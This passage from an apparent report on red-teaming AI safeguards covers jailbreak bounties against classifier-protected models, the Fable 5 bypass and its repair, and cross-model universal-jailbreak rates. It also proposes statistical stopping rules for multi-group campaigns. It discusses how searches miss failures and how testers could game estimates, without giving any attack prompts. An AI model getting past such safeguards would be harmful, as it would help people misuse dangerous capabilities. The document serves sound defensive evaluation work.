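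The safeguards in the seven-day demonstration held for the first five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic accepted one of their jailbreaks as universal, called another borderline and rejected the other two. If the demonstration had ended after five days, entrants would have found no universal jailbreak.

The two searches tested different systems. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and this was apparently the version used in the public demonstration. The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons, and its automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions.

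Luck could also explain the difference. Suppose that both systems were equally hard to break and that finding a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average. A bounty with 4,720 hours of searching would still end without one 28 percent of the time. An average estimated from one find is very uncertain, but the two results are compatible with safeguards of the same strength.

Before the demonstration, Anthropic replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' queries against classifiers built with its improved method, and fewer attacks got through than with the prototype. This gave Anthropic some reason to think the method was stronger, but nobody had aimed those attacks at the new system, a limitation stated in the paper. Once people could adapt their attacks to a new version, they broke it in a week. A laboratory that changes its safeguards therefore can't show that an earlier clean result still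 holds by replaying old attacks.

The clean result excluded one bounty report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifier had worked as intended. That distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, and a coverage campaign would count the mistake as a failure type because it needed its own fix.

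Anthropic later described this work as a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". That summary omits the earlier thousands of hours of searching that found none.

### What later bounties missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results from Anthropic's continued testing of new versions, which used much the same method. On a system with the same basic design as in early 2025, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in about 695,000 queries. They found one in 226,000 queries on a redesigned version, and none in 569,000 on a version of the redesign that needed less compute. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that last version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

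This is probably the clearest published example of a blind spot in a red-teaming campaign. The bounty's participants searched for a long time without success, and then people with different skills and tools succeeded. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final version without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success per hour is constant, this supports an average of at least about 570 hours per universal jailbreak, but only for searchers like those who took part.

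Adding up everybody's hours may also exaggerate how deeply a campaign has searched. In the original bounty, the 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each. The people who later found the four universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, by their own estimates, and the one on the redesigned system took 100. If a searcher needs to build up experience with a system before breaking it, then 47 people working 100 hours each could find jailbreaks that 183 people working 26 hours each would miss, even though the total hours are almost the same. The race between groups treated all team-days as equal, so it can't account for this effect.

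### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. A few vetted partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports what outside testers had found by then.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the final version of the hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when the model came out. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, was also still testing at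 that point. Its public bounty on similar safeguards had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak.

The institute's results were still improving, so a drawdown rule would have given it no reason to stop, and it kept searching. Anthropic released the model during the search and said in the system card that it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. Anthropic planned to update its defences quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak.

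The first challenge came almost at once, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that the hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs, and the others contained only general information that was already public.

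The second had far larger consequences. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

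#### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic places the Amazon finding inside that margin.

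The government evidently took it more seriously. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

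Most of the public argument for the "minor" rating therefore comes from the company with the most to gain from it. But the company's main claim is factual, and anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check it.

On the severity scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards, the comparison with other models can determine a jailbreak's class. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero for capability gain and automatically goes into the lowest class, CJS-0. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that finds the software vulnerability Log4Shell. It would have been severe in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today. A team that applies the drawdown rule to this scale would have to keep rescoring its best find, because it can become less severe as other tools improve.

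If the testers were looking for the worst failure, the bypass doesn't refute their claim, because the Amazon technique was not a universal jailbreak. If they were aiming for coverage, the bypass counts against them, because Anthropic had to train a new classifier to block it. Even then, the bypass may not have been a new type of failure. The UK institute had already got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities before the release, and an outsider can't tell whether the two techniques relied on the same weakness.

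#### The repair

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few replies that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The second claim matters because an attacker can keep trying until a reply gets through.

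The repair is also narrow. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that the classifier only catches the request and sends it to an older model. Someone who finds another way to ask may not trigger it. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company opened a new bounty for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

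### Two models that held and two that broke

Campaigns on different models are hard to compare because one model may have attracted better attackers. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem at FAR.AI in July 2026 by running the same list of attacks against several models. The list had 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests in each of five areas of harm, and kept testing it in an area only if it worked on at least four of the eight.

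| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random list | Universal jailbreaks, expert's list | Average cost of each find, random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average costs are total spending divided by the number of finds. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works reliably. Outside biology, where neither model broke under the random list, that estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Under $300" is therefore a little too low for Gemini, but the ranking is the same either way.

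For the two models that testers did not break, the published figure is a lower bound of about $14,200 in each area. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have exactly the same bound for biology because, when a test finds nothing, the bound depends on how many attacks the testers tried and what they cost, not on how close the model came to breaking. A longer list of attacks would have given a higher bound for the same model.

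If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of attacks like these would work. But the techniques can combine into more than 100 million attacks, so the test can't rule out 300,000 that work, though most of those would be variations on a few ideas.

A fixed list can show that one model is easier to break than another by the same means. The gap between 63 finds and none is far too large to be luck, and it can't be due to one model getting more attention. The settings differed slightly, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doing less reasoning in the first round than the others, but Timm and colleagues expect less reasoning to make a model easier to break.

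The list is least informative about the two models that passed. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests and found that Fable 5 and its predecessor stopped nearly all static attacks, which disguise a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. Franco counted successes on individual requests, not universal jailbreaks, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a team with only static attacks would have stopped before trying the attacks most likely to succeed.

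The expert's list produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random list, but mostly against the same weak points. Across the two models that broke and the five areas, the success rates of the two lists had a rank correlation of 0.93. A laboratory that added the expert as a second searcher would therefore have gained much less coverage than the number of finds suggests.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Two weeks earlier, the expert's list had yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. It yielded none in Grok 4.5, although that model did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. The version of Fable 5 that resisted the attacks in July already had the new classifier, so its score doesn't show how good the launch version was.

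FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety".

The UK institute has so far broken every system it tested, so it can usually report more than a lower bound. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also finds that a model's general capability explains only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, so a laboratory shouldn't shorten a campaign just because a new model is more capable.

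### Why the searches ended

We have no evidence that any group in these cases left because its results had fallen or because another group had left. The demonstration had a closing date, and FAR.AI reached the end of its list. A separate Anthropic bounty closed on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. The release schedule seems to have determined when that bounty ended.

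Fable 5 is unusual because one group's success stopped the others. When Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, anyone attacking it through ordinary access had to stop, whatever they had found so far. Franco's study came out on 15 June, so unless he had early access, he had at most about three days with Fable 5. In theories of exit waves, groups leave together after bad results or after one group departs. A find that is serious enough, or that a government thinks is serious enough, can apparently also make groups stop together.

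Testing those theories requires data on individual exits, which the totals don't show. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited to its first bounty, 222 never became active, meaning they sent fewer than 15 queries or triggered the classifiers fewer than three times. Some may have tried it and given up, and others may never have started. To spot an exit wave among the active participants, we would need to know the day each person stopped, their recent results, and what they knew about everyone else's results. Fixed closing dates make this harder still because they cut off the people who would have stayed longest.

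### What a late find proves

A jailbreak found after a release does not prove that the testers stopped too early, because many more people are searching by then. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average. A campaign of 1,000 hours has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. If 5,000 users then spend two hours each attacking the model, together they have a 63 percent chance. The laboratory may still have been right to stop at 1,000 hours, if finding the jailbreak early was not worth another 9,000 hours of testing.

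The known cases are also a biased sample, because a jailbreak that leads to export controls makes the news and a campaign after which nobody finds anything does not. Some attackers will keep what they find to themselves, which biases the sample the other way.

A fairer test would look at many campaigns together. If groups always stop when they put the chance of an unfound jailbreak at 20 percent, about one campaign in five should miss a jailbreak. Late finds at about that rate would mean that the rule was working as intended, while a rate of four in five would mean that the groups were badly overconfident. The test only works if groups write down the probability before they stop.

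Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to hold for several days, which is about the closest thing to such a forecast in these cases. On 30 June, three weeks after the release, the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the model had been open to the public for only about three of those 21 days.

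## Writing a stopping rule for several groups

Anthropic published its forecast for Fable 5 at the time of release, which was unusual. A stopping rule has to go further and state, before the search begins, which results would end it. Nobody seems to have published such a rule for several red teams, so much of the procedure here applies results from other fields by analogy.

### What official guidance says about testing time

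The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer releases a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

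An appendix to the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a testing period that suits most risks and methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat this as a requirement, although the code gives it only as an example. They report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to it.

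Suppose a jailbreak takes one team 50 days to find on average. A team with 20 days would have a 33 percent chance of finding it, and a team with five days about 10 percent. A minimum testing period prevents the most rushed tests, but it doesn't depend on what testers find, so they can't use it to decide when to stop.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice for outside evaluators but excludes red-teaming. Its advice on preparation is still useful. It recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the objectives, the experiments and even a draft of the report before starting work on the model.

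### Decisions to make before the search

Before the search starts, the laboratory should write down whether its goal is to find the worst failure, achieve coverage or measure effort. It should also define what counts as a successful attack and how to tell whether two attacks belong to the same type. The goal and the classification should be settled in advance because the stopping date for the earlier twelve-day log depended on both. The choice of goal is a judgement that depends on what the laboratory will do with the results.

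The laboratory should also keep one version of the model unchanged between checks. If engineers repair it every evening, the log mixes failures from several versions, and an estimate from that log doesn't accurately describe any one of them. Engineers can test their repairs on a separate copy. If the groups find a dangerous failure in a model that the public is already using, the laboratory should repair the model immediately and restart the count for the affected area.

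**The groups should have different areas and methods.** Littlewood and colleagues' theorem favours an even spread over methods if the laboratory has no reason to prefer any of them, and evidence from software testing supports this. *CART* tested seven AI models in every combination of attacker and judge, always against the same target, Kimi K2.6. The choice of attacker accounted for 74 percent of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 6 percent. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 produced failures in 58 percent of tests on average, compared with 13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates don't show whether the attackers found different types of failure, which a laboratory most needs to know when it hires a second group.

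Some overlap is still necessary, because two groups finding a type separately is much better evidence than one group reporting it twice. No theorem gives the right amount of overlap, but a quarter of the work in each area seems a reasonable start.

**The stopping rule should say when the groups share results.** Keeping results private can make groups search for longer and stop them from all following the same lead, but it also prevents one group from finishing another's half-working attack. A sensible compromise is to keep results private until the first planned check and then share partial successes. One coordinator should see everything from the start. This timing is a judgement, since the theorems about private results come from much simpler searches.

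The coordinator should also limit who can read the full log. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws can be worth more to an attacker than the software's source code. A list of working jailbreaks is at least as easy to misuse.

### Leaving, moving and ending

**The rule for leaving should be separate from the rule for ending the search.** A group may leave on its agreed date, once it has handed over its notes and another group can cover its area. Its departure should not change the conditions for ending the search. In the exit models, each group provably leaves when continuing no longer benefits it, so a departure is little evidence of whether the laboratory has found enough.

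**A group should use drawdown only to decide when to move its effort.** When its best result for the week falls a set distance below its earlier best, it should try another method or area. The drawdown theorem doesn't cover this use, so this recommendation is a judgement, though Malladi and colleagues' experiment gives it some support.

*CART* uses a different method to move effort between categories of risk, and it works better for categories that have had little testing. For each category with n tests and f failures, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1. It then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with no failures in four tests has an average draw of 17 percent, compared with 2 percent for one with no failures in forty, so a few tests without a failure don't rule a category out. But the method can still concentrate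 effort heavily in one category. In the tests of AI agents, malicious tool registration received the largest share of the attempts. A laboratory that wants coverage should therefore set a minimum amount of testing for every category.

**The search should end only when every area passes.** On dates fixed in advance, the coordinator calculates an upper estimate of the missing mass in each area, and the area passes if the estimate is below a stated limit. The statistics behind the estimate are well understood, but the limit is a judgement and should be lower where a missed jailbreak would do more harm. Areas with few or no successes need a different measure, such as the remaining belief that a jailbreak exists, with an allowance for a blind spot shared by all the groups. If that allowance keeps the belief above the limit, the laboratory needs to bring in a group with a new method or restrict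 what the model can do in that area.

The groups' contracts should end a week or two apart, so that the coordinator has time to see whether one departure has slowed the other groups. If every contract ends on the same day, the search ends that day whatever the log contains. The laboratory's own team should commit to staying until every area passes. Any retention payment should go to the group whose exit would do the most damage, as in the subsidy example with the contractor and the institute. The payment should depend on logged attempts, because paying for a clean result would reward the group for finding nothing.

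### A twelve-week campaign

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory's own team works on chemistry, a government institute on hacking and a contractor on fraud. An automated attacker spends a week in each area in turn. Each group costs $20,000 a week. The model has 36 failure types (12 in chemistry, 14 in hacking and 10 in fraud), though the laboratory doesn't know this. Three of the chemistry types, including the most severe, can be found only with the contractor's method.

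This is the campaign under the combined rule:

| Week | Groups on chemistry / hacking / fraud | New types | Total found | Worst severity that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 21 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 | 24 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 28 | 9 |
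| 9 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 1 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 30 | 7 |
| 11 | 1 / 2 / 0 | 1 | 31 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 31 | 3 |

After twenty business days, at the end of week 4, 15 types are still unfound. Under a drawdown rule with a limit of 4, all the groups stop after week 5, because that week's worst jailbreak scores 4, which is 4 below the record of 8. They leave 13 types unfound.

Under the combined rule, the coordinator checks each of the three areas after weeks 6, 9 and 12. An area passes if the upper estimate of its missing mass is below 10 percent. The coordinator counts each type at most once per team-day and allows a 5 percent chance of error, divided equally among the nine possible checks. By the Poisson approximation, the upper estimate is then a constant divided by the number of successes. The constant is 5.2 if no type has appeared exactly once, and 7.3, 9.1, 10.8 or 12.4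 if one, two, three or four types have.

| Check | Area | Successes | Types seen once | Upper estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | Chemistry | 48 | 2 | 19% | continue |
| Week 6 | Hacking | 48 | 3 | 23% | continue |
| Week 6 | Fraud | 64 | 0 | 8% | pass |
| Week 9 | Chemistry | 90 | 4 | 14% | continue |
| Week 9 | Hacking | 78 | 2 | 12% | continue |
| Week 12 | Chemistry | 126 | 3 | 9% | pass |
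| Week 12 | Hacking | 102 | 2 | 9% | pass |

A single check on the pooled results would have ended the campaign in week 6. The three areas together had 160 successes and five types seen once, which gives an upper estimate of about 9 percent. The many repeats in fraud would have hidden how much was left in the other two areas.

After fraud passes, the contractor would normally stop work. The laboratory pays it an extra $20,000 to work on chemistry until week 10, where it finds the three types that the other groups can't, one with a severity of 9. These finds also keep the chemistry estimate high at the week 9 check, so the new method correctly delays the end of the search.

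With a common deadline, every group keeps its original assignment for twelve weeks. In this example, the extra work on fraud yields nothing new, and the groups working on chemistry never find the contractor's three types.

| Rule | Group-weeks | Cost | Types unfound | Worst severity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | 20 | $400,000 | 13 | 8 |
| Common deadline | 48 | $960,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | 46 | $940,000 | 5 | 9 |

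The combined rule costs $540,000 more than the drawdown rule and finds eight more types, at an average of $67,500 each. A laboratory that only wanted to know whether a jailbreak of severity 8 existed would have wasted that money.

This rule does better than the deadline only because it moves the contractor. If the contractor's method had found nothing new in chemistry, both rules would have left eight types unfound. The estimate can't replace a new method, either. Suppose the chemistry log under the common deadline had 96 successes and one type seen once. The upper estimate would be under 8 percent, and chemistry would pass with four of its twelve types unfound. A stricter rule would let an area pass only after a group new to it had searched there for a week or two.

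Hacking passes its check even though three of its 14 types remain unfound, because those types are rare among the groups' successes. If an area fails its last check, the committed team should keep searching while the laboratory delays the release or restricts the model in that area. If five chemistry types had been seen once in week 12 instead of three, the estimate would have been 11 percent, and about two and a half more group-weeks without a new type would have brought it down to the limit. The laboratory would also need to allow for the extra check when it divides up the permitted error.

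### How the rule goes wrong

Each part of the procedure can fail in a way that leaves signs in the log:

| Part of the rule | How it goes wrong | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and failure types | The coordinator merges types after seeing the results | The number of types falls just before a check |
| Areas and methods | Groups drift to the easiest area | One area has most of the attempts |
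| Sharing | Every group copies the same lead | Similar prompts from all the groups soon after results become public |
| Leaving | One departure becomes an excuse to end the campaign | Attempts fall in every group after one exit |
| Drawdown | Poor scores close an area instead of moving a group | An area closes while many of its types have appeared only once |
| Final estimate | Testers report the same find repeatedly | Second sightings follow quickly, from the same group and in nearly the same words |
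| End dates, commitment and pay | The paid group stays but stops searching | Hours stay constant while attempts or their variety fall |
| Reopening | Staff treat a major change as a minor one | The model's version number changes but no new testing follows |

Testers who want to finish can lower the estimate by logging the same finding twice. At the week 9 check, chemistry had 90 successes and four types seen once, for an upper estimate of 14 percent. If testers had logged each of those four attacks again the next day, chemistry would have had 94 successes and no types seen once. The upper estimate would have fallen below 6 percent, and chemistry would have passed even though testers had found nothing new. A second sighting should therefore count only if another group finds the type, or if the same group finds it again without starting from the earlier prompt.

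Testers paid for each new type have the opposite motive. They may split one type into several, which raises both their pay and the estimate, so the campaign runs too long. If engineers fix one type and another disappears with it, the two were probably the same type. The person who sorts attacks into types should have no financial interest in the number of types or the end date.

Rating severity too low can also end the work early. If the record is 8 and the drawdown limit is 4, a tester who scores a 6 as a 4 has a reason to abandon that line of attack. If severe failures have their own limit, scoring them just under the cut-off removes them from the calculation. The coordinator should look for scores that bunch below a cut-off and have someone who doesn't know the state of the campaign rescore a sample.

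Honest raters will disagree too. In *CART*, six AI models reviewed the verdicts on 282 cases and agreed much more about whether an attack had succeeded than about how risky it was. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. It becomes suspicious when the testers' scores are nearly always lower, especially just before a check.

Managers can improve the figures by changing what they count, a problem Sistany describes for the share of known flaws fixed before a release. Suppose a laboratory has fixed 18 of 30 known failure types, or 60 percent. If it declares ten of the unfixed types out of scope, the share rises to 90 percent although the model is no safer. Sistany proposes reporting the ratio together with the scope and settings of the search. A report that a campaign ended on time needs the same information, including any areas the laboratory dropped during the campaign.

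### Reopening the search

Before the search ends, the laboratory should list the events that would reopen it. The EU code already requires developers to do something similar by stating the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists grounds for updating that assessment, including further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents or near misses, and better methods of evaluation. A developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that calls for an update. Developers also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

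For red-teaming, the list should also include any change to the safeguards, a jailbreak of a similar model, and a large fall in the cost of automated attacks. The groups should specify which areas each event reopens. A new tool for running code might reopen only the hacking area, but replacing the main classifier should probably reopen every area.

News of these events often comes from outside the developer. The European Commission's code mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a released model and asks developers to give independent evaluators continued access. A developer normally can't block publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, so it needs to be able to restart a search and repair the model within about six weeks.

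#### Continuing at a lower rate

Some failures will remain even if none of these events happens, so the laboratory should keep a small search going after the campaign. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a result about how long a failure can survive this kind of testing. Let qₜ be the lowest possible chance that round t finds the failure, given that every earlier round has missed it. If engineers repair whatever the testers find and later updates preserve the repairs, then

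P(the failure survives n rounds) ≤ (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ) ≤ e^(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ))

The rounds don't have to be independent. If the sum of the q's grows without limit, testers will eventually find the failure with probability 1.

A method adds little to that sum if the laboratory rarely uses it. Suppose only human testers can find a certain failure, with a 5 percent chance in each week they work. If they work one week in ten and automated testing runs in the other weeks, the average chance is 0.5 percent a week, and the failure has about a 77 percent chance of going unfound for a year. If they work every second week, that chance falls to about 27 percent. When several groups search at the same time, the laboratory can't simply add their chances, because the groups may miss the same failures.

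If testers cut back the search too quickly, they may never find a failure. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding it in the first quarter, and that chance halves every quarter after that. The failure then has about a 65 percent chance of never being found. If the chance of finding it were instead a steady 10 percent each quarter, it would have about a 12 percent chance of remaining unfound after five years.

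Majumdar and Chavan also bound the time needed to find every failure. If there are N failures and each has at least a chance ε of discovery per round, then ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. For the 36 types in the example, with a 5 percent chance per week and 95 percent confidence, that is 132 weeks. To get the same guarantee from a twelve-week campaign, each type would need a 42 percent chance of discovery every week. A method has no chance of discovering a failure it cannot reach, so the theorem supports continued testing more than it supports any particular end date.

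New features can keep adding failures. Majumdar and Chavan show that when longer conversations make new attacks possible, a laboratory may eventually repair each attack yet always have at least one unrepaired.

#### Retesting old failures

Their theorem also fails if an update undoes an earlier repair. *CART* stores the prompt, reply and verdict from every test, so testers can rerun old failures after the model changes. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a set of harmless requests with the old attacks. A new filter then has to block all the attacks and none of the harmless requests, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

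A single refusal on retest proves little, because a model can refuse an attack once and comply the next time. By the earlier bound for clean results, it takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures, to show that an old attack now works less than 1 percent of the time. That takes little effort if the attack is automated, but it can take a lot of work if a person has to conduct a long conversation each time. The laboratory could run the full retest for severe failures and a shorter one for the rest, and report which retest each failure received.

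#### Repairing faster

At some point, money spent on faster repairs may do more good than money spent on further searching. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. This threshold rises with the value of a working attack to the attacker and falls as the attacker's search costs increase. In one of their numerical examples, an attack has the same 58 percent chance of success whether the defender invests in both discovery and repair or only in discovery, but investing in both cuts the expected time an attacker can use the system by more than half. The numbers are illustrative, and faster repair helps only when the laboratory notices the attack. It also can't take back weapon instructions once somebody has them, so in chemistry the laboratory should rely mainly on finding failures before release.
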